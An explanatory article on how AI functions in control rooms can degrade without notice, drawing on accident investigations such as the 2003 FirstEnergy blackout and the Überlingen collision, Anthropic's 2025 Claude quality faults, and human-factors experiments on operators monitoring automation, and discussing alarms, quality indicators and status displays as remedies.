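# Alarms, Quality Indicators and Status Displays for AI Systems That Degrade Unnoticed

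## What counts as degradation of an AI system in a control room, and why can it go unseen?

In a control room, a small team monitors and controls a large plant or a widely spread service, such as a power station, a refinery, a railway or an electricity grid. Many control rooms run around the clock, with several people on each shift. The operators watch displays of the current state, respond to alarms, follow procedures and step in when automatic controls are not enough. Grid operators, for example, keep frequency and voltage within limits, switch lines in and out of service and, in the worst case, cut off some customers so that the rest keep their supply.

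Operators see almost none of this directly, so they depend on instruments and software. Some of that software now relies on trained models, which learn their behaviour from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The part of a control-room system that relies on such a model is its AI function. An AI function can get worse while its output keeps arriving at the same pace, in the same format and with the same apparent confidence, so the operators who act on it may have no sign that anything has changed.

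### Where AI enters the control loop

How much harm this can do depends on how directly the AI function affects the plant. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) starts from the control loop, meaning the functions, including human operators, that directly influence the state of a plant in real time. Bye works at the Halden project, a research programme in Norway, and has nuclear plants in mind, but most of the scheme also fits other control rooms.

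Automatic controllers sit at the centre of the loop and hold a quantity, such as the level in a tank, at its target. A trained model can do this too. Bye describes a chemical-industry case in which engineers tried a machine-learning agent on a tank where they could not use a classic controller, and it worked perfectly after training. Further from the centre, a model can filter alarms before they reach the operators, because one disturbance may set off more alarms than anyone can read. It can also propose a diagnosis, run parts of a procedure or advise on the next action. Bye's diagram also includes an AI that bypasses the control room and runs the plant by itself unless operators interrupt it.

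Argonne National Laboratory tested a diagnostic system at a facility for components of sodium-cooled reactors. The engineers say it identified a faulty sensor and explained the problem to operators, according to Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, but one sensor is not enough to estimate an error rate. Forecasting is further along than diagnosis. Blue Wave AI Labs and two utilities, Constellation and Southern Nuclear, developed an application that forecasts thermal limits for boiling water reactors while they run. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave the three companies a 2025 innovation award for it, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

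Plants also use AI outside the loop, to plan maintenance or search years of event reports. The users are engineers, who have time to check an answer. Bye warns that such a tool can become part of the loop. If someone connects the same search tool to a display that advises operators during a disturbance, it needs the same scrutiny as anything else in the loop.

### Adoption by late 2026

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools already in service. One predicts how much charge the batteries on the grid will hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, update every hour and average the results of several models. ERCOT nevertheless calls its adoption of AI slow,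 partly because the models are hard to interpret. The pressure to adopt AI comes from the control room, where operators face data overload and a growing mental load. A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, lists both among the problems that AI might ease.

AI has spread quickly in US nuclear plants, but mostly in their offices. IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted; Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report at length. One product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the company Atomic Canyon launched it in August with help from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and other industry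 bodies. Its models were trained on public documents of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and draw on the industry's operating records. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) lists two initial tools, one for general knowledge and one for operating experience, and a troubleshooting tool in development. Spectrum stressed that NIVA and the language models of another supplier, Nuclearn, report to humans and are kept well away from plant operations.

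That description may soon be out of date. On 30 July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) announced a product that combines sensor readings with work orders and procedures, so that staff can diagnose equipment and manage alarms in real time. The company says that several plants already use it and respond to alarms faster, but it gives no figures. Its stated users are engineers, so by Bye's test it is outside the loop, but its output still enters the loop if an engineer follows its advice and tells the control room to disregard an alarm.

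Some officials want to go much further. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a presentation by a US Department of Energy scientist about a future in which AI could replace people in power plants. Bye, however, expects ordinary industrial plants to keep some requirement for human oversight. AI functions in control rooms are still so new that most of the evidence on how operators cope with degraded ones comes from older automation and faulty instruments.

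### An example from a grid control room

A hypothetical AI tool in a power-grid control room forecasts line loading, the share of its safe capacity that each transmission line will use. When the tool predicts that a line will be close to its limit, the operators redirect power before the line overheats.

Every day an engineer compares 20 of these forecasts with the loading that meters later recorded. The recorded loading is the ground truth, the correct answer that staff check an output against and often learn only later. A forecast counts as wrong if it missed by more than an agreed margin. In normal service, 5% of the checked forecasts are wrong, or one a day on average.

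### Six kinds of degradation

Degradation is any loss of quality in the AI function compared with an earlier state, from slightly worse output to complete failure. It is silent if it produces no error message and no obvious change in the form of the output. A grid tool has degraded if its error rate climbs from 5% to 10%, even if every forecast still looks reasonable. A tool that has been wrong in 5% of cases since its first day may be unfit for some jobs, but it has not degraded. Bye remarks that 94% correct answers might do in some applications, while nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

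Nuclear engineers studied degraded equipment long before they had AI functions. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025 but dating back to a 2010 draft, examines how faults in sensors, monitoring, automation and communication links affect control room operators. Much of this applies to AI functions because they depend on sensors and links like any other software, but a trained model can also fail when no component has broken.

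In the grid example, the kinds of degradation look like this:

- Faulty inputs: a temperature sensor sticks at 12 °C during a heatwave, and the tool underestimates the power that air conditioners will draw.
- Drift in the inputs: summers grow hotter than any in the data on which the tool learned.
- Drift in the relation between inputs and answers: new batteries charge whenever power is cheap, so the same weather and the same hour now load a line differently.
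- An unannounced change of model or software: the supplier installs a version that is better on average and worse on the two busiest lines.
- Late or frozen output: the forecast on the screen is three hours old, and nothing on the screen gives its age.
- Loss of part of the function: the tool stops covering one region, and the map shows its lines in the colour that normally means "no problem".

Drift is the general name for a change over time, in the inputs or in their relation to the correct answers, that makes a trained model less accurate. A little notation separates the two cases. Let *x* stand for the inputs (weather, time of day, which lines are in service) and *y* for the true loading. The cases that the tool meets follow a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

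P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*)

Hotter summers change P(*x*), how often each set of inputs occurs. The tool then has to forecast in conditions for which it had few or no training examples, and it may do so badly. The new batteries change P(*y* | *x*), how often each loading occurs for given inputs. A mild afternoon that used to load a line to 70% now loads it to 85%, even though every input is within its usual range. Monitoring only the inputs can reveal the hotter summers but not the batteries' effect.

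The model itself does not change in either case. Bye notes that engineers can, to a certain extent, verify that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, as they would for ordinary software. The grid tool would pass that check throughout its decline. ERCOT lists continuous tuning as a drawback of machine learning, and says tuning is needed because the grid changes, sometimes very fast.

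### Why operators miss it

A forecasting model is a formula, so when its input is the stuck temperature, it returns a loading of 74% as quickly as usual and to the same number of digits. A failed lamp goes dark and a crashed program leaves an empty window, but a wrong 74% looks the same as a right one. Language models make the problem worse because a mistaken diagnosis reads as fluently as a correct one. Bye therefore distinguishes a system's trustworthiness from the user's trust in it, and points out that operators can trust a system that gives wrong answers.

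ERCOT's analysts found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous inputs to the software that dispatches generation. Some could go undetected for more than six months, even though ERCOT was well staffed, had a team assigned to look for anomalies and used a rule-based check meant to catch them. The case concerns market software and a conventional check, so it gives no error rate for AI functions, but it shows that bad data can go unnoticed when the numbers look ordinary.

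The operators might still catch a wrong 74% if the right figure stood beside it, but ground truth arrives late and sometimes not at all. For a forecast made a week ahead, it arrives long after the shift that used the forecast has ended. If the grid tool predicts an overload and the operators redirect power to prevent it, the line stays cool. It would also have stayed cool if the prediction had been false, so the meter reading alone cannot show whether the warning was needed. Diagnoses have a similar problem, because nobody knows whether a pump's bearing was worn until someone opens the pump.

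Even where checks are prompt, degradation can go unseen because the errors are scattered. If the grid tool errs independently on 5% of cases, the chance of finding no errors in a day's 20 checked cases is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the chance of finding at most one is 74%. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the engineer will still find at most one error on 39% of days, and those days look like ordinary good ones. Finding two errors in a day doesn't prove that the tool has degraded, since the healthy tool produces two or more on 26% of days. The operators see less evidence than the engineer because the errors fall on different lines and shifts. One person may meet a single odd forecast in a week and attribute it to the weather.

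Automatic control can also hide degradation, a problem much older than AI. Take a tank whose controller holds the level steady. If the tank starts to leak, the controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the displayed level does not change. Only the valve position shows the leak. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can no longer compensate and the level drops. The same can happen around an AI function. If a demand forecast is consistently too low, automatic controls call on reserve generators to make up the shortfall. The frequency, which operators watch, stays normal while the reserve they would need for the next breakdown shrinks.

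### Alarm, quality indicator and status display

If operators cannot see degradation in the output, something else has to measure it, such as a health monitor, which is software that checks whether the AI function is working as well as it should. Designers can pass the monitor's findings to operators through an alarm, a quality indicator or a status display, each of which gives operators different information.

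| Signal | Question it answers | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Do I have to act now? | A tone and a message: no new forecast for 40 minutes, and one line is near its limit |
| Quality indicator | How far can I rely on this output at the moment? | A mark beside one line's forecast of 74%, with a likely range wider than usual |
| Status display | What is the AI function doing, in which mode, with which inputs, and what is missing? | A standing panel with the model version, the time of the last update and the weather stations that have dropped out |

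An alarm signals a condition that the operator must act on within a limited time, and one that is false or needs no action is a nuisance alarm. The same fault can therefore need an alarm at one hour and only an entry on the status display at another. If the weather data stop updating at three in the morning, when every line is at half its limit, the status display is enough. If they stop on a hot afternoon with a line at 95% of its limit, the operators need an alarm, because they may have only minutes to find a substitute for the forecast.

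A fallback mode is a defined way of working with part or all of the AI function switched off, and it should exist before it is needed. For example, grid operators could return to the power-flow study they ran before they had the tool.

Operators also draw conclusions when no alarm sounds. Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when none does. Nuisance alarms reduce compliance. Silent degradation is harmful because operators who rely on the alarms assume the system is still working properly. A health monitor does not entirely remove that danger, because if the monitor stops working, the panel can look the same as it does when all is well.

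## What happened when control rooms lost a function without knowing it?

Official investigators have reconstructed several accidents in which a warning system had stopped working and people took its silence to mean that all was well. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software, maintenance work and an autopilot rather than AI. They show, sometimes to the second, who knew about the fault and why the news did not reach the people in charge.

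### FirstEnergy's alarms, August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout left up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario without power, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). It started in northern Ohio, in the territory of the utility FirstEnergy. Operators there ran the grid through an energy management system, a group of programs that collects measurements from substations, displays them and sounds an alarm when equipment enters a problematic state. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs the afternoon from phone transcripts, equipment records and interviews.

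At 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. New measurements piled up behind it and overflowed its memory buffers. After that, no alarm sounded, appeared on a screen or reached the log. Most of the rest of the system kept working. It collected valid measurements, let operators control equipment and sent accurate data to neighbouring grid companies. The operators could still have found the later line failures by checking their screens one at a time, but they expected an alarm if anything important changed, so they saw no reason to look.

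| Time | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls | Nobody |
| 14:20 | Remote terminals at substations begin to fail | Computer staff, through automatic pages |
| 14:27 | A major line shared with the utility AEP disconnects and reconnects | AEP, which phones FirstEnergy at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and a backup takes over the stalled program | Computer staff, through an automatic page |
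| 14:54 | The backup server fails too | Computer staff, through an automatic page |
| 15:05 | The first of three major lines fails for good | Neither FirstEnergy's operators nor the regional coordinator |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | Computer staff, who believe they have fixed the fault |
| 15:32 | The second major line fails | A tree-trimming crew nearby, and soon the regional coordinator |
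| 15:41 | The third major line fails | AEP |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating | Computer staff and at least one operator |

The automatic pages went to the computer staff, and nobody told the control room operators. The task force wrote that the computer staff would have known that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. FirstEnergy maintained that the staff did not know the alarms had failed until 15:42. Either way, the restart at 15:08 misled them. The startup diagnostics correctly showed that the server and all the expected programs were running, but the alarm program was not producing any alarms. The staff did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving again.

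The displays gave some clues. The operators' screens normally refreshed every one to three seconds, but with both servers down a refresh could take as long as 59 seconds. On several paper charts the pens stayed at the last valid measurement while the paper kept moving, so each chart showed a flat line. The task force found no sign that any operator noticed. (Frozen displays were a known hazard by then: Lorenzo had described a chemical plant with frozen screens in 1990.)

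Other people tried to tell the operators what was happening. When AEP called at 14:32 about the shared line, FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing at his end. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its substation, and the operator answered that he had received no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP dismissed part of its own evidence as a "fluke" and went to check other equipment. The lack of alarms at FirstEnergy may have made AEP doubt a correct reading. From 15:35 a nuclear plant, another power station and a second FirstEnergy control centre reported disturbances. The operators began to suspect that something was wrong, but they thought the problem was on someone else's grid because their own screens showed nothing.

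The operators had worked without alarms for 88 minutes before one of them reported the problem. FirstEnergy and its supplier later concluded that only a complete restart of the energy management system would have restored the alarms. Staff discussed a restart that afternoon but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer functions until the restart finished.

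Earlier knowledge might have changed the outcome. In the task force's simulation, cutting 500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 4% of FirstEnergy's load at the time, before 15:41 prevented the loss of the Sammis-Star line, which failed just before the blackout spread. The investigators were less sure that the cut would have saved the third major line, because a tree was about to touch that line.

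An alarm system can also warn operators of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, criticised the company for having no procedures to keep operators continually aware of the state of their monitoring tools. The North American Electric Reliability Council's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) objected to naming "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributed the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines, and its operators had no simulator training for emergencies, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what callers told them. A warning that the alarms had stopped would have corrected only the operators' ignorance of the failure, which led them to dismiss the phone calls.

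### The regional coordinator's tools on the same afternoon

A second control room, at the Midwest ISO (MISO), might have caught the problem. MISO was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator and watched over the grids of several companies. One of its main tools was a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltages and flows throughout it. A second program used the result to work out what would happen if another line or power plant failed. MISO regarded both programs as still under development.

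At about 12:15 the estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large error because its model still showed a line in service that was out. The size of the error made the problem visible at this point. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the line's status and had a good result by 13:00. He then went to lunch thinking he had restored the system, but he had forgotten to switch the trigger back on.

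Somebody noticed the problem at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because another line had gone out of service at 14:02, and that outage was also missing from the model. An engineer suggested this explanation at 15:09, but a MISO operator mistakenly told him that the line was in service, and it took another 20 minutes and a phone call to correct the mistake. The tools returned to normal automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

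Another MISO tool, the flowgate monitor, kept running but gave wrong results. It checked selected groups of important lines for possible overloads. When FirstEnergy's first major line failed at 15:05, the monitor's model still included it, so the monitor predicted that losing the second line would cause no overload. The second line failed 26 minutes later and the overload appeared. Of that day's failures, this one most closely resembles an AI function degrading unnoticed.

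### The conflict alert at Zurich, July 2002

A program at FirstEnergy broke by accident, but technicians at the air traffic control centre in Zurich took a warning function out of service for planned work. The controller on duty did not know it was unavailable.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both flights. Its radar system had a conflict alert designed to show a warning on screen two minutes before two aircraft would come too close, and to sound an alarm once they had. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal accident investigators, the BFU, gives the sequence of events in Universal Time.

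Technicians arrived at about 21:10 to change how the centre divided up its airspace. By 21:18 they had put the controller's workstation into a fallback mode, which cut its link to the main radar computer. The workstation could no longer automatically label aircraft with their flight plans or show visual conflict warnings. At 21:23 the technicians also switched off the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres. The controller had first refused because he needed the phone, but agreed when the departing system manager asked again.

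The controller knew that he was in fallback mode and remembered that it raised the minimum distance between aircraft from five nautical miles to seven. He did not know that the visual conflict alert was gone, and most of the other Zurich controllers whom investigators interviewed did not fully know what the mode disabled. A memorandum from the previous week announced the fallback mode without explaining this consequence, and the system manager left it out of his spoken briefing. The workstation marked an unavailable radar mode in red but did not indicate when the conflict alert was unavailable.

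His workload was growing too. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, a practice that management had tolerated for years. A delayed Airbus then needed guidance to Friedrichshafen airport, so he was working at two screens with different scales and on two radio frequencies. The backup phone was faulty, and he spent time trying to reach the airport tower. Three extra staff were in the room that night, including one to support him, but nobody had told him what their jobs were.

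At 21:33:24, just over two minutes before the collision, a conflict alert went off at another control centre, in Karlsruhe, Germany. Its controllers tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They heard a busy signal at first and later a ringing tone, because technicians had reconnected the lines at 21:34:37, but nobody in Zurich answered. The BFU thought it very probable that the controller there ignored the ringing because no one had told him the phones were working again.

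The controller noticed the conflict himself and told the Tupolev to descend at 21:34:49, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance systems instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew followed the system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The sound warning in Zurich still had its own connection, and the computer issued it at 21:35:00. Nobody in the room heard it, and later checks found no technical fault.

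The BFU concluded that the visual warning, had it been available, would have appeared on both screens in time for the controller to keep the aircraft apart. The causes it listed were the late reaction on the ground, the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against the advice of their on-board system, unclear international rules about such advice, and how the centre staffed its night shifts. The missing warning was not among them, but one of the BFU's recommendations asked the Swiss authorities to ensure that a controller's workstation shows when the conflict alert has failed or is unavailable.

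### An autopilot that hid the approaching loss of control

In the Ohio and Zurich cases, a warning function was unavailable. On China Airlines Flight 006, the automation was working, and its operation concealed how close the aircraft was to its limits. The investigators' findings differ slightly from the account sometimes given, in which the autopilot hid an engine failure from the crew.

A Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985 lost useful thrust on one of its four engines. The crew knew this, and the captain became absorbed in the flight engineer's attempt to recover the engine. An aircraft with less thrust on one side tends to turn towards that side, and the autopilot kept correcting for this. According to the official findings, reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*, the captain did not disengage the autopilot in time, and it "effectively masked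 the approaching onset of the loss of control". The aircraft then fell steeply. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985* gives peak forces of 4.8 and 5.1 times gravity during the descent. The crew regained control, but the aircraft had major structural damage and two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

As with the leaking tank, the automation kept the visible result near normal while it ran out of room to correct. A display of how much correction the autopilot was applying could have shown the trend. But the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to watch the flight instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The flight instruments already showed some of the evidence, so another display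 would have helped only if he had looked at it.

### A warning that never worked

A function can also be missing from the first day, which is not strictly degradation but leaves the user with the same false belief. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and pilots were supposed to see a message when the two readings disagreed. Boeing meant the message to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose buyers had ordered an optional indicator. Boeing's engineers found the error in 2017, and the company left the correction for a later software update. Airlines learned of the error only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 with 189 people on board.

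That aircraft had a badly calibrated sensor. Indonesia's investigators noted that because the message never appeared, the crew of an earlier flight could not report it, and maintenance staff lost a clue that might have led them to the sensor. Boeing said pilots did not need the message to fly safely, but mechanics also depended on what pilots reported.

### Two cases with trained models

There seems to be no public investigation yet of an accident in which an AI function in a control room degraded unnoticed. The closest well-described cases come from an online service and a hospital.

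In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had lowered the quality of answers from its language model Claude. The first fault began on 5 August, when the company's system sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of job. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Two more faults in late August disrupted how the model chose its words, and some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers.

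Users complained, but their complaints did not point to one cause because the three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could examine. Even without those rules, the first fault would have been hard to find by sampling. It affected 0.8% of requests, so a daily check of 20 random requests would have included an affected one on only about 15% of days. The trained model had not changed, so testing it on a correctly configured server would have found nothing wrong.

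In the hospital case, conditions around the model changed. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model to warn staff of patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but switched it off in April 2020 because of false alerts. The Covid-19 pandemic had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever meant. A fever that would earlier have suggested a bacterial infection now often came from the new virus. In the notation used for the grid tool, both P(*x*) and P(*y* | *x*) had changed.

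Staff soon noticed this degradation because it produced extra alerts. If the same shift had made the model miss patients instead, the wards would have had fewer alerts than usual, and people could have taken the drop as a good sign.

### The missing signals

In most of these cases, a person or machine had the information that the people in charge needed. The investigators named the first and fourth signals in the right-hand column, and the others are inferences from the accounts.

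| Case | What the people in charge did not know | How long | Missing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | The alarm program had stalled | 88 minutes | An alarm for the failure of the alarm system |
| MISO's state estimator, 2003 | Its automatic trigger was off | About an hour and a half after the repair | The time of the last automatic run |
| MISO's flowgate monitor, 2003 | Its model included a line that had failed | 26 minutes until the next line failed | A mark on the result that the grid data were out of date |
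| Zurich, 2002 | Fallback mode had removed the visual conflict warning | About 20 minutes | A notice at the workstation that the warning was unavailable |
| China Airlines 006, 1985 | The autopilot was running out of room to correct | Until the crew lost control | A display of how hard the autopilot was working |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2017–2018 | The disagreement message did not work | More than a year | A notice to airlines that the function was inactive |
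| Claude, 2025 | Some requests were going to the wrong servers | About four weeks | A continuous quality check on live requests, by server type |
| Michigan sepsis model, 2020 | Patients no longer resembled those the model had learned from | Weeks at most | A warning that the inputs had shifted |

These cases show how a loss can go unnoticed, but not how often it does. Investigators write long reports about disasters, but rarely about faults that someone spots in time or that happen on a quiet day. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed several times before August 2003, and none of those failures became well known. A failure rate has to include the harmless failures too, which is why the NRC studied both individual events and how common such faults are in nuclear plants in its work on degraded instrumentation.

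## How well do operators notice degradation without help?

Experimenters can measure how many people notice a fault and how long they take, because they introduce the fault themselves and know exactly when it began. Accident investigators rarely have this information. Psychologists have run such experiments since at least the early 1990s, mostly with conventional automation or false instrument readings, and only a few of the recent ones involve AI.

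### Watching an automated monitor

Pilots and control room operators do some tasks by hand while automation handles others. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how this affects people's ability to notice when the automation fails. Forty participants completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

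The researchers varied the automated routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes under automation, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing failures than those with alternating reliability. When participants had nothing to do except watch the systems, they noticed failures very efficiently under either condition. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them when they had other work to do.

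Operators of an AI function that has performed at one level for months are in much the same position as the participants with constant reliability. The participants with changing reliability did better, but they experienced a change every ten minutes, which gave them a reason to keep checking. The grid tool's error rate might double once in three years, which would give its operators much less reason to check.

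The automation in that experiment failed repeatedly. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman tested what happens when it fails only once. Participants did a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or a complex one alongside other tasks. With the simple task, and with several tasks at once, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last ten. People who had only the complex task noticed it equally well early and late, perhaps because the task kept them occupied without dividing their attention. Half an hour is short compared with a control-room shift, although operators on shift also take breaks and talk to each other.

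*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested how well people notice when automation misses a real fault or raises a false alarm. In the experiment, 96 participants watched several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives people something to check, but a miss leaves the display looking normal, as silent degradation does. Participants also noticed fewer failures of either kind when their workload was high.

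The automation's reliability made little difference to how well operators detected its failures. This means that operators miss more failures as reliability falls. If reliability drops from 95% to 70%, the automation fails in 30 cases out of 100 instead of five, and operators who still catch the same share of failures miss six times as many.

Car drivers have a similar problem when they do something else while the automation drives. In the experiment described in *Effect of NDRTs on Driver Behaviour Patterns During Silent Automation Failures*, the automation failed without warning, and drivers with an additional non-driving-related task (NDRT) left their lane significantly more often and took longer to take over. A driver still finds out quickly because the car starts to drift out of its lane, whereas a grid operator may wait a day for the meter reading that contradicts a forecast.

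### Complacency or a sensible use of attention?

Parasuraman and his colleagues attributed the poor detection to complacency, which roughly means monitoring automation less closely than one should because it seems to be working. In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as novices.

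In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to calling operators' behaviour complacent. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that doing so blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. They argued that nobody can look at everything at once, so a researcher can say that an operator looked too rarely only after someone has worked out how often a sensible operator would have looked. Even an operator who looked exactly that often would miss some failures, or notice them late, because they would happen while she was looking at something else.

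A small calculation shows why sparse checking can be sensible. Suppose a grid operator checks the AI tool every *T* hours, and each check costs *c* minutes of attention. The tool fails at an average rate of λ times an hour. Each hour of undetected failure does as much harm as losing *k* minutes of attention. On average a failure begins halfway between two checks, so it lasts *T*/2 hours before she finds it. The average cost per hour is then:

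*c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2

The first term falls as checks become rarer, and the second rises. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*k*)

If a check takes two minutes, the tool fails once in 400 hours and *k* is 400, the best interval between checks is two hours. If the tool fails only once in 1,600 hours, the best interval doubles to four hours. Each failure then goes unnoticed for two hours on average instead of one, even though the operator is still checking at the best interval. The formula is crude because it assumes that one check always reveals a failure, but it correctly shows that a more reliable tool justifies less frequent checks.

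The operator can choose the best checking interval only if she knows the failure rate, λ. Suppose degradation raises it from once in 400 hours to once in 100. She should now check every hour, but if nothing alerts her to the degradation, she has no reason to change the interval that suited the old rate.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the idea of an optimal schedule to the flight simulation itself, assigning a cost to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. Unlike in the formula above, the best strategy in this model was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so what counts as optimal depends on how one sets up the costs. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that participants with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became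 more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

In the 2019 experiment, eye tracking showed that participants spread their attention roughly equally across the three levels of reliability. If people relaxed most with the most reliable display, they should have neglected the 95% one. Equal attention is closer to the recommendation based on the sampling model, but the task was different, and people may have looked at each display in turn just because that is easy.

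The dispute matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If operators are careless, a supervisor can reasonably tell them to check more often. If they already divide their attention sensibly, the same instruction takes time from other tasks and may make the control room as a whole do worse, so it would be better to make checks quicker. In the example with one failure in 400 hours, cutting a check from two minutes to half a minute reduces the best interval between checks from two hours to one. The experiments don't settle which account is right, and both could be true of the same person on different days. Either way, people with several tasks notice some failures late or not at all.

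### Nuclear crews with missing and wrong readings

In a study published in 2019, Kaarstad, Nystad and colleagues tested two crews of professional operators in Halden's nuclear simulator. The NRC summarises the study in its review of degraded instrumentation. Each crew went through five accident scenarios, such as a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor's cooling water to make steam. One scenario had no instrument failures. In the other four, some readings were missing or incorrect, with medium degradation in two and high degradation in two. The researchers rated each crew's performance and interviewed the operators afterwards.

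The crews detected the degradation in most scenarios. When they missed it, they were busy with reasonable work, either on parts of the accident that did not depend on the failed readings or on the details of the procedure they were following. This resembles the result from the flight simulation, although here the competing task was an emergency in the same plant.

Detection usually began when one operator pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew. The crew then compared it with other indicators. Sometimes they took an action that should have changed a reading in a known way, such as opening a valve, and saw that the reading stayed the same. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators largely kept callers' reports to themselves and so missed the chance to detect the problem this way.

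These methods would probably work better for some AI functions than for others. If an AI system diagnoses a leaking valve, operators may be able to check the diagnosis against flow and pressure readings. They can't check a forecast of tomorrow's demand this way, because the actual demand isn't known yet. They can compare it with another forecast, but that helps only if the other forecast doesn't rely on the same faulty inputs.

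The crews were confused at first and in most cases took longer to manage the accident. They struggled to form an overall picture when they had not detected the degradation, and still needed extra time to identify the problem when they had. Instrument failures also led crews to use incorrect procedures.

Operators reported less trust in the displays when information was incorrect than when it was missing. The NRC's summary does not explain the difference, but one likely reason is that a crew can see which reading is missing and look for it elsewhere. A wrong reading looks like all the others, so once a crew has caught one, they have to wonder whether the rest are wrong too. If that explanation is right, an AI function that leaves out a forecast when its data are missing will lose less trust than one that fills the gap with a poor guess. The ratings came from only two crews, so they do not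 prove this.

Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, ran an even smaller experiment with more deceptive readings, described in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*. They wanted to study cyber-attacks such as Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged equipment in an Iranian nuclear facility while the displays showed normal operation. They asked one crew of two operators to handle accidents in a simulated plant. The scenarios they analysed included two with true readings and four in which some indicators showed normal values despite the accident. In one type of accident, two valves opened that should have stayed shut, and in the other, a relief valve stuck open.

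The reactor core always had enough cooling. The operators said that some readings did not fit their own control actions, and in one scenario they joked that it could be a cyber-attack. Another scenario reminded them of Three Mile Island, the accident on which the researchers had based the stuck-valve scenarios. Despite their suspicions, the operators did not reach a diagnosis. They explained that their job was to follow the procedures and keep the plant safe, and that they would normally find out what had gone wrong once the plant was stable.

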